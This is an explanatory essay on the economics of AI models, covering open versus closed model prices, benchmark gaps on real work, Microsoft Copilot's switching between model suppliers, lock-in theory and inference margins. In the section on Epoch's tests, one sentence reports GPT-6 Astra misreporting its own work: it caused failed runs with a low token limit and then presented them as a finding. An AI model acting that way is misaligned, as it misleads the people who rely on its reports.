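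Nagle and Yue also studied OpenRouter in 2025, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, and found much the same puzzle. Closed models accounted for about 80% of use, although open models typically reached about 90% of their performance for far less money. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers across the whole market could save roughly $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. That estimate assumes benchmarks measure what buyers care about. If they don't, part of the $25 billion is what buyers pay for quality that benchmarks miss.

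### How buyers responded to prices and new models

Many companies can host the same open model, and some models had more than 20 hosts. Prices for the same model varied widely, even though the hosts' products were nearly identical. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate their elasticity of 1.11, which means that a host that undercut the others gained little extra business. Bertrand's theory predicts that the cheapest host would take almost all the customers.

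Hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they treat customers' data, which is probably why some could charge more. OpenRouter also chooses the host for many requests, based on more than price. Still, if even identical weights don't sell as a perfect commodity, different labs' models are unlikely to.

The estimate covers only open models, and it includes customers who moved from one host to another. The whole market must therefore respond less to lower prices, at least in the short run. Its response could be much stronger over a year or more, because companies need time to find new uses for AI.

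The leading models changed quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten models had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at half of all use early in the year, Google then took the lead with just over 40%, and xAI gained a large share in late August.

Customers seem to switch models easily, but they have often switched to a newer model from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Some customers also stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out with better scores.

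Most companies in the Azure data appear to rely on one model. The share using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most of those that used several still did over 90% of their work with one. The researchers think these companies were mainly experimenting.

That finding is weaker than it looks, because Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time and didn't yet offer Anthropic's. A company that bought GPT from Azure and Claude from Amazon would count as using one model. OpenRouter's data has the opposite bias, because people who want only one model have less reason to use it. Its customers are also mostly young companies and app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of their use.

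Figures for 2026 are less complete. SemiAnalysis reported in August that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, enough to pass OpenRouter's total for 2025 in less than three days. This shows that the use of open models has grown enormously, but the use of closed models has grown too, and Fireworks' figure doesn't show what share of the market open models have. In July the investor Gavin Baker guessed that cheap models produced most tokens but not most of the value, which is consistent with Fireworks' figure.

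The discount on the best open models has shrunk. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. Other hosts can undercut Moonshot now that the weights are public. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so few companies can run it on their own machines.

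### Equal scores and unequal work

If benchmarks miss a lot of what buyers care about, a cheap model with the same score may be a poor substitute. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this by giving models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the criteria they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

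In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on the real tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee.

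A difference of 17 points is large, but the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. Another test of professional work ranked the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering.

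An earlier pair of models had similar differences. Lee reported overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

Two models with the same average score can differ widely on the work a particular customer needs. This helps the labs, because each can charge more in the fields where its model is ahead. It helps them less if customers can send each kind of work to a different model.

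Open models seem to fall further behind the best models when people use them for real work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work by typing commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Opus 5.5 66.4%. But Kimi came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models on real users' sessions. According to 问舟, its measures include whether users confirm that a task is done, how often they complain or correct the model, and how many of the model's commands fail. Amazon's Ergo came 32nd, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

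Amazon's own results show the same problem more clearly. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, it published scores on DeepSWE, a public programming test, and on a private set of software tasks from its own businesses. It had kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model completed at the first attempt.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
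|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

The best and worst of these models are less than 9 points apart on DeepSWE, and the two leaders are open. On the private tasks the spread is 41 points, and the two newest closed models are well ahead. Amazon had a strong incentive to make Ergo look good, so its finding that Opus 5.5 scored 20 points higher than Ergo is believable. But Ergo also beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation, so open models are following closed ones even on private tasks.

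Public tests that are hard enough can also show a gap between the models. On FrontierSWE v2, Ergo scored 31.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% (Aleinikov, 2026, *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*).

### When the cheaper model is worth it

Ergo did Amazon's private tasks at about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Whether a buyer saves money overall also depends on how much a failed task costs them.

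Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and every failure costs the buyer F dollars to find and fix. Ergo fails 34.6% of the time and Opus 14.7%, so the expected costs per task are:

- Ergo: 0.10 + 0.346 × F
- Opus: 1.00 + 0.147 × F

These are equal when F is about $4.50, the cost of four and a half minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. The buyer should choose Opus if a failure takes longer than that to sort out, and Ergo if it takes less. When F is $50, Ergo costs $17.40 per task and Opus $8.35. The break-even value of F rises with the price of the job. It would be about $90 if an attempt cost $20 with Opus and $2 with Ergo.

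Even if Ergo were free, the break-even point would rise only to about $5. But if Ergo completed 80% of the tasks at its present price, the break-even point would rise to about $17. So for this kind of work, makers of cheap models have much more to gain from better results than from lower prices.

The real saving may also be smaller than nine-tenths. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how Amazon charged for stored text. Both models finished in under four minutes and chose the same title, but Opus supplied 32 verified links and Ergo supplied 20. Opus also asked before including a personal topic, which Ergo included without asking. Bien thought Opus was worth the extra money for this job.

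A buyer who can check results cheaply can do better by trying Ergo first and sending only the failures to Opus. Before checking, that costs about 45 cents per task: 10 cents for Ergo, plus $1 for Opus on the 34.6% of tasks that Ergo fails. It completes at least as many tasks as Opus would alone, and it is cheaper than using Opus for everything if checking each Ergo result costs less than about 55 cents. Automatic software tests often cost less than that, but a minute of a $60-an-hour programmer's time costs $1.

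This arrangement is close to what Nadella recommends, and it would cut Anthropic's revenue from these tasks by about 65%. But Anthropic would still receive more than three-quarters of what the buyer spent on models, because the tasks the cheaper model fails would go to Anthropic's model, which costs ten times as much.

The same reasoning applies to cheaper models from the same lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and is worth its price only on long, complex or difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues likewise write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks. But Lambert thinks the labs have so far found enough harder tasks for their best models. He writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed models keep making more valuable work possible, leaving open models in "perpetual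 catch-up".

### Results that would favour each side

Private tests will be more informative than public ones. Nadella's forecast will look much stronger if the next open models come within two or three months of the best models on tasks like Amazon's, and weaker if they keep matching closed models on public tests but stay 20 points behind on private ones.

It would also help to know how customers divide their spending, not only their tokens, between expensive and cheap models. Prices are another useful sign. In 2025 closed labs almost never changed a model's price after launch, and new versions usually cost about the same as the old ones. Anthropic's 20% cuts in autumn 2026 broke that pattern. Further cuts soon after the release of a good open model would suggest that buyers had started to see open and closed models as substitutes.

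The most useful data would track the work that companies gave to frontier models in December 2026 and show which models were doing it a year later. Both sides expect much of the routine work to have moved to cheaper models by then. They disagree about whether companies will have found enough harder work to replace it, so researchers would also need to compare those companies' total spending on frontier models at the two dates.

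## Whether a product can swap one model for another

A company that sends a model a contract and gets back a list of problems can switch models in an afternoon. Switching the model inside an agent is harder, because developers may have spent months fitting the harness to the old model. Microsoft's bet depends on a harness that works with any model, while the labs' bet is strongest if the best agents come from companies that build the model and the harness together.

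### What ties a model to its harness

The labs' main argument for building both the model and the harness is that a model trained on one harness's tools and formats tends to make more mistakes with another's.

Instructions also tie a product to a particular model. Suppose an agent often stops before it has tested its work, so its developers add a sentence telling it to continue until every test passes. They find the right wording by trial and error, and over a year they make hundreds of such corrections. A new model may not have the old one's faults. If it's already thorough, the same sentence could make it spend an hour on a one-line change. Parekh reports that Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot at Microsoft, feared that building Copilot for a single model would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors".

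Some of an agent's memory, such as a plain-text note that a client wants prices in euros, works with any model. But if a company has trained a model further on the company's own work, no other model can use the changed parameters. A half-finished task is also hard to hand over to another lab's model, because the labs hide much of the reasoning behind their models' actions.

Changing models partway through a task also wastes stored calculations. At each step, an agent's model has to take account of everything in the task so far. To avoid processing all of it again, the supplier caches the intermediate results and charges much less for text the model has already processed. Another model can't use that cache because its parameters are different.

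Suppose a task running on model A has built up 200,000 tokens of text. Model A costs $4 per million new input tokens, model B costs $2, and both cost a tenth as much for cached text. Rereading the text with A costs 8 cents a step. With B it costs 40 cents at the first step, because the text isn't cached there yet, and 4 cents at each later step. Switching to B therefore saves money only if the task has more than nine steps left, leaving aside the cost of output and new text.

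### What loosens the tie

Caches and hidden reasoning matter only when a product switches models in the middle of a task. A router can avoid both problems by choosing a model before the work starts, or by splitting the work into parts and giving each to a separate agent that needs little background.

The router has to guess how hard a task is before any model has tried it. A short question such as "Is clause 14 all right?" could need a long answer. The choice also has to be quick and cheap, or it uses up the saving. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) presents a model that Microsoft built for fast decisions of this kind, and reports that it beats general language models at them on both speed and quality.

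Common interfaces make it easier to keep the same tools when switching models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a company write one connection to its customer database and use it with any agent that supports the standard. Companies can package such connections with written instructions as a plugin. According to *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's release log for its Copilot Cowork agent, customers can upload a plugin they made for Claude and Microsoft's software will convert it automatically. This makes it easier for a company to leave Claude, because it can keep using the plugins it built.

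Private evaluations, which Nadella recommends for comparing models, can also show which instructions a new model still needs. A company can run its test cases on the new model, delete an old correction from the instructions, and run the tests again to see whether anything gets worse, rather than finding out from customers' complaints.

### Copilot's second supplier

Microsoft has tried swapping models in Copilot, which began with OpenAI as its only supplier. Their partnership let Microsoft use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. But by the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint.

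Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he said later. Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, objected to the price. Parekh, retelling the story from *The Information*, says Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did Excel calculations better and made better-looking slides. Microsoft added the models to the office version of Copilot that September. In *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot*, McKay pointed out at the time that GitHub Copilot was already using them for its more advanced agent features.

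Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models offers evidence to both sides of the debate over whether models are becoming commodities. Microsoft added them within months to a product it had built around OpenAI's models, which suggests that a product can switch models. But Microsoft paid for Anthropic's models when it could use OpenAI's for free, which it wouldn't have done if it thought they were interchangeable.

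### The argument over Copilot Cowork

In March 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, an agent for long office tasks. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, told Fortune (2026) that it used Claude and the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Microsoft's version runs in the cloud, under the security rules that already protect the customer's Microsoft 365 data. Copilot Cowork was a main attraction of E7, a new software package that cost $99 per user per month.

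Ben Thompson thought the launch undermined Microsoft's whole position. In *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that profits go to the parts of an industry where one company integrates two things that customers can't easily combine themselves. Apple earns most of the profit in smartphones because its hardware comes with its own software. Thompson thinks the model and the harness are becoming such a pair. He wrote that by launching an agent that "is not model agnostic", Microsoft was admitting, at least for now, that it couldn't make a competitive one from interchangeable parts.

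Thompson's main technical evidence is Claude Opus 4.5. The model drew little attention when Anthropic released it in November 2025, but some weeks later Claude Code could suddenly finish jobs it couldn't before. He credits changes to the harness. But if the product improved that much while the model stayed the same, the example mostly shows that harnesses matter. Another company could have paid Anthropic for access to Opus 4.5 and built a better harness for it. Copilot Cowork is stronger evidence, because Microsoft had strong reasons to avoid depending on Anthropic's harness and used it anyway.

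Thompson put the argument to Nadella in their Stratechery interview in June. Nadella answered that Cowork's models were substitutable. He said the version he used already ran mostly on GPT, and that Microsoft had one harness for Cowork, GitHub and its security products, which could take models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or anyone else. Thompson conceded the point during the interview, but after checking, he added a note to the published version saying he could find no documentation for using Cowork with models from companies other than Anthropic. Microsoft's own FAQ still listed Anthropic.

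Thompson was right about what customers could buy. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that month that Cowork offered no choice of model and wouldn't work if a company had switched off Anthropic's models. On 16 June, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) confirmed that the finished product ran on Anthropic's models. Only customers in Frontier, an early-access programme, could choose GPT-5.5.

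Nadella's description has since come true, at least for the choice of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 arrived in July. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), Cowork added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 in one week of November. For Frontier customers, the router can also split a large task among several models working in parallel and combine the results.

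It's less clear what happened to the harness. Spataro said in March that Cowork used Anthropic's, and Nadella said in June that it used Microsoft's. Either Microsoft replaced the harness in under three months, or the two executives meant different parts of the software.

### How interchangeable Copilot's models are

A product that offers several models may still rely on each for different tasks. ilyagrebnov writes that when Cowork went on general sale, its router was set up to send slides and graphics to Anthropic's models and research with citations to OpenAI's. According to the same log, OpenAI and Microsoft worked together to tune GPT-5.6 for Microsoft 365. The log also includes an announcement of Cowork 1, a cheaper model that Microsoft trained further on Cowork's own tasks.

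Microsoft seems to agree with the labs that a model works better when it's trained for its harness, but it wants the training to fit Microsoft's harness. It can get a lab to help with that because it can offer the lab tens of millions of users. A small software company probably can't, so swapping models may be much easier for the largest platforms than for everyone else who takes Nadella's advice.

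Microsoft can move work between model suppliers. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's in 2026, Lamanna shifted more of Copilot's agent work back to OpenAI, because Microsoft pays no fee for those models. In July, Microsoft also began using its own MAI models for some app features (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*).

Even so, Parekh reports that Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. With a little over 30 million corporate users, that is about $5.50 per user per month, out of a list price of $30. (That makes the estimate Sofi cites for Copilot's revenue, $2 billion to $4 billion a year, look too low.) Microsoft buys this much Claude even though it has a frontier model it can use without a fee and a router that looks for the cheapest adequate option. Some of the spending probably comes from customers who pick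 Claude from the menu, but the rest suggests that V − W, the extra value of the better model, is well above zero for part of the work.

Lamanna has also said that Copilot Cowork costs 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork, and credited the choice of models. Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Goes Out of Preview* reports this from the June release, when most customers could use only Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. If the figure is right, most of the saving can't have come from choosing between rival labs' models. A router can also save money by choosing between one lab's large and small models, and Anthropic could offer such a router itself.

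### The coding market

Programmers were the first large group of customers to choose between products tied to one lab and products that offer several models. GitHub Copilot had an early lead. In November 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Nadella that Copilot's share had fallen from most of the market to under 25% in a year, while the market had grown about tenfold. If its share fell from 80% to 24%, for example, its sales would still have tripled.

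Fortune (2026) wrote in May that first the start-up Cursor and then Claude Code had overtaken GitHub Copilot. Like GitHub Copilot, Cursor was built largely on other companies' models, so it must have won on the rest of the product. Claude Code, by contrast, is made by a lab that trains its own model.

Nadella told Thompson that Cursor had mattered less than Anthropic's arrival with a new model and a new way of working, in which an agent carries out a whole task instead of completing lines as the programmer types. He came close to conceding Thompson's argument about integration, although Claude Code's cheaper tokens also contributed to the change.

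GitHub Copilot has since become more of a multi-model product. In June 2026 Microsoft began charging by usage and made its own small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, the default in the automatic setting for individual users, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In October, *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Jaloza, 2026) announced that Copilot would soon decide which tasks to run on the programmer's own computer and which to send to the cloud. Nadella's favourite feature has one lab's model check another's work, which a product with a single lab's models can't offer. Copilot Fusion's top test ranking also suggests that a company doesn't have to be a lab to build a leading agent, although it doesn't show that Copilot is winning customers back.

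The leading coding tool changed twice in about two years, so programmers can evidently switch products, not only models, without much trouble. Their work is in ordinary files that any coding tool can open. An office worker's emails, calendar and permissions are much harder to move to another supplier.

### How experience turns into lock-in

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu and colleagues, shows how a company can become tied to one model even if its contract doesn't stop it from leaving. The paper's mathematical model includes an established developer, a rival that arrives later, a "deployer" that builds a product on one of their AI models, and the product's users.

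In the first period, only the established developer's model exists. That developer sets a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness covers documentation, tools and rights as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes the product better and increases its use. In the second period, the rival arrives with a low fee, and the deployer chooses one of the two models and adapts it.

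Two things carry over from the first period. Using the established model teaches the deployer's staff how to adapt it, so adapting it again is cheaper. And whatever the established developer published helps with the rival's model, because the deployer can reuse the tools and settings. If Q is how much people used the product, k is the strength of the learning and η (eta) is the developer's openness, the deployer's costs in the second period are proportional to:

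- 1 / (1 + kQ) with the established model
- 1 / (1 + η) with the rival's model

Both developers charge the low fee by then, so the deployer stays if kQ is at least η. A low early fee raises Q, which helps keep the deployer. Openness also raises Q, but it makes the rival more attractive.

Xu and colleagues find that the established developer has three strategies worth considering, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, where each unit of use earns the deployer 5, the fee is 0.5 or 2.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

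| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Use in period 1 | Model in period 2 | Use in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Rival's | 14.1 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Established | 7.5 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Established | 13.6 |

When experience matters little, the developer charges as much as it can and accepts that the deployer will leave. When experience matters more, the developer finds it worthwhile to keep the deployer, and does so by publishing less, which makes the product worse in both periods. When experience matters a lot, the developer can charge a low fee and recover the lost revenue. The deployer learns so much that the developer can be fairly open and still keep it as a customer.

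This leads to what the paper calls the openness trap. Suppose k is 0.26 and a government requires full openness. The developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and use in the second rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. The combined benefit to all the companies and users falls by about 3%. But if k were only slightly lower, at 0.25, the same rule would raise the combined benefit by about 6%.

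If part of what the staff learned also helps them adapt the rival's model, the established developer has more trouble keeping the deployer, and the openness trap can disappear. If all of it carried over, the learning would help both models equally, and the deployer would leave if the developer had been open at all.

How locked in a company is therefore depends on what its staff have learned. Knowing which contracts make good test cases is useful with any model, but knowing which sentence keeps a particular model from stopping too early is not. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by having teams with varying experience of the old model do new tasks on both models. If the experienced teams need less work than the others only on the old model, the company is locked in, but if they need less on both, it can switch easily.

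Real companies differ from the paper's deployer in ways that mostly weaken the lock-in. The deployer considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt the first model, while a careful company would think ahead, as Lamanna did. The deployer also uses one model at a time, whereas Copilot's developers gain experience with several at once. Finally, the paper assumes that the two models are about equally capable. The deployer could switch to a much better rival model even if it had to start again, which is roughly how Anthropic got into Copilot.

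### Who gains from each source of lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur agree with Nadella that models themselves are easy to swap. They expect lock-in to come from everything around the model, and list four sources.

The first source of lock-in is the material that builds up around a model as a company uses it, such as conversation histories, document indexes, custom instructions, tests and workflows. This currently favours platforms, because most companies keep their records in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, largely out of the labs' reach, and Microsoft 365 holds many of their other records. A lab could get round this by owning the agent that works across these systems. Narayanan and Kapur warn that open standards could keep that agent layer thin and easy to replace, in which case the value might go to customers and to the firms that connect their systems. Microsoft's converter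 for Claude plugins is an early sign that the layer could be easy to replace.

Platforms also have the advantage in ecosystems, where each new user attracts more outside developers and each new developer attracts more users. Windows and GitHub grew this way. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Narayanan and Kapur think Claude's plugins are still too few to keep anyone from leaving.

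The labs could build a stronger network effect by training on their customers' work, so that each customer improves the model for the others. Companies have mostly refused to allow this, but that might change if just one in each industry accepted a good enough offer. If one insurer let a lab train on its claims decisions, its competitors could soon buy a model that had learned from those decisions. The competitors would then gain little by withholding their own records, and the lab would have an advantage that no platform could easily copy.

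Contracts are the most familiar way to keep customers from switching models. Both labs and platforms can use multi-year agreements, minimum spending and prepaid credits, but experienced buyers demand the right to leave, and competition regulators can easily spot such terms. Bundling favours Microsoft and Google because only companies that already sell the rest of the bundle can do it. It has worked slowly for Microsoft. Fortune reported in May that less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers were paying for Copilot.

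The last source is people's habits. Staff who do a task with AI for long enough may get worse at doing it without AI, and they also become skilled at using one product. This helps the company whose assistant people already use, which so far favours the labs and Google. Fortune found that Microsoft's consumer chatbot was far behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in usage.

Habit and reputation matter most when buyers can't judge the work even after they receive it. Economists call such products credence goods, and legal advice is a standard example. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI's help with writing and difficult judgments to be similar, so customers may stay with a name they trust even when switching would be easy. Nadella's remedy, private evaluations, is weakest for this kind of work. A law firm can count the problems a model missed in 500 old contracts, but it can't as easily score advice to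 settle a case the client might have won.

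## Whether selling model output can stay profitable

A lab can charge more when its customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur think products can make leaving hard, but that a lab selling only its model's output has almost no such protection. In their July 2026 essay, they predict that competition will push the price of inference towards the cost of producing one more token. At that price, a lab would earn little towards the cost of training its next model. Anthropic, however, has a gross margin of about 85%, so if its costs didn't fall, its prices would have to drop by about 85% to reach the cost of serving its customers.

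### How well the conditions hold

The prediction rests on Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Most industries avoid this, but Narayanan and Kapur think labs selling inference have unusually few ways to do so, because their models and costs are similar, none has a local monopoly, prices can change freely without collusion, and customers can switch easily.

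They argue that buyers can easily see how similar the models are, since hundreds of benchmarks compare them and the frontier models cluster near the top. Apple avoids this problem by not competing on numbers such as megapixels. But benchmarks can make models look more alike than they are. In Epoch AI's November test, two models with almost the same index score were 17 points apart on real work. Microsoft also pays Anthropic heavily for models in Copilot, though it could use OpenAI's without a fee. The condition is closer to being met for routine work, where an open-weight model is often good enough.

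The labs' costs are also less similar than the theory requires. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to spend similar amounts on training for a given quality of output, and even more similar amounts on inference. But Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, which can make its inference cheaper, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Even if the models were identical, the lab with the lowest costs, probably one that owns its computing hardware, could undercut the others and still make a profit.

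Location protects the labs very little from competition. A railway could charge a lot in a town that no other line reached, but labs and their rivals can answer requests from data centres almost anywhere. Some customers want their requests handled in a particular country, but rivals can meet that demand too. Sacra notes that American hosts such as Fireworks run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on machines in the United States and don't keep customers' data. The cloud provider a customer already uses has the advantage most like that railway's, but this advantage belongs to the cloud providers, which also sell the models of Anthropic's rivals.

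The condition about prices is harder to judge, because sellers can avoid a price war without agreeing to anything. If two labs split 100 customers equally at a price of 40 a month, and each customer costs 10 a month to serve, each lab earns 1,500 a month. A lab that cuts its price to 39 could take every customer and earn 2,900 in one month. But if the labs then undercut each other until the price reaches 10, neither earns anything afterwards, so both do better by keeping the price at 40. This restraint stops working when there are many sellers. With 20 labs, each earns only 150 a month at a price of 40, so undercutting brings in more than 19 months' profit in one month. Narayanan and Kapur rely on this when they say that fierce competition from models below the frontier makes collusion very unlikely. They also acknowledge that the Bertrand model describes a single round of pricing and leaves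 out switching costs.

Model prices have started to fall, but slowly for a market in which they are supposed to fall to cost. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But the $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters was only about 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been.

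The claim that switching costs are low has better support, at least for companies that build on the API. Sacra cites a report in *Forbes* that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Spellbook's reason for switching also complicates the labs' plan to escape low margins by selling products, since a lab that competes with its API customers may lose them.

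### Railways, fibre and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur also draw on the history of six capital-intensive industries: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the value went to the businesses that used it. Telecom companies laid so much fibre in the late 1990s that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, by their figures. Prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. Airlines have typically earned net margins of 2–4%.

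An airline pays for the aircraft, the crew and most of the fuel whether or not the last seat sells, so it's better off selling that seat for $30 than leaving it empty. When airlines have too many seats, they all do this, and the average fare can fall below the average cost of carrying a passenger. A lab that has reserved computing capacity for years ahead is in a similar position. If its customers need less than it has reserved, producing another token costs it almost nothing, and it gains from selling that token at nearly any price.

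Narayanan and Kapur mention a weakness in the comparison. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecom companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. If he is right, an unregulated AI industry could keep more of the value it creates. Narayanan and Kapur therefore rely on the Bertrand argument as well as the history.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the two exceptions. Cloud providers became more like software companies by adding services that customers build into their own systems, fees for taking data out, and discounts for committing to a minimum spend. Amazon Web Services had an operating margin of about 37% in 2024. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC became almost the only company able to make the most advanced chips, and its gross margin that year was about 56%.

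These two exceptions among the six industries deserve extra weight because they are the most recent and the closest to AI. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect any lab to achieve TSMC's position, so they think the labs will have to follow the cloud providers and become more like software companies.

Anthropic's gross margin is 85%, compared with the 75% or more that enterprise software has had for decades. But a software company can sell the same program for many years, while a lab's customers want a new model within months. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A lab therefore has to keep paying to develop new models, and its gross margin leaves out that cost.

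### The $16 trillion sum

Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much revenue the labs would need if they accepted thin margins and tried to make up for them by selling more. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering this over five years would take $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion in profit a year. If net profit is only 5% of revenue, the industry would need 20 times that amount in revenue, or $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

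This calculation counts the investment twice. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore already recovered that year's share of the cost of its chips and buildings.

Suppose instead that depreciation makes up half of the industry's costs. Depreciation of $0.8 trillion a year then means total costs of $1.6 trillion, and a 5% margin requires revenue of about $1.7 trillion. For the larger investment, the figure is about $3.4 trillion. (Investors would probably want a better return than this.)

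The corrected figures are a tenth of the originals, but still about 25 to 50 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites more than $40 trillion a year in economic value generated by knowledge workers. AI companies would have to collect between 4% and 9% of that, compared with 40% to 80% under the original figures. Thin margins would therefore make the investment hard to recover, but not clearly impossible.

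### What a shortage of computing does to prices

SemiAnalysis has argued that the labs can sustain high gross margins because computing power is scarce, which leaves them little reason to undercut each other. Narayanan and Kapur reply that any shortage is probably temporary, because companies are building more data centres and researchers keep finding ways to produce more tokens from the same chips.

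The reply is incomplete, because labs also choose how much capacity to have. In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman analysed two sellers who first decide how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Under their assumptions, the sellers limit their capacity and the price stays well above cost, even when their products are identical.

Suppose 100 customers value a service at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, and capacity costs 10 per customer served. With two labs, each builds enough capacity for 30 customers and the price is 40, whereas simple Bertrand competition would have pushed the price down to 10. The usual extension of this result gives a price of 32.50 with three labs and about 18 with ten. Margins could therefore outlast the present shortage as long as only a few companies can afford enough computing to compete.

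The labs don't seem to be limiting capacity, though. Anthropic's commitments alone come to about $895 billion, and hosts of open-weight models are adding capacity too. If each company builds for the share of the market it hopes to win, the total could easily exceed what customers want, as it did with fibre.

The prices of computing contracts are a small clue to how long the shortage will last. Rijo reports that Anthropic says computing under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year ones. A data-centre owner who expected the shortage to last would be reluctant to lock in a low price for years. But owners may also discount long contracts for their certainty, and Anthropic may have signed some of its contracts before prices rose.

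### Who collects the gain from scarcity

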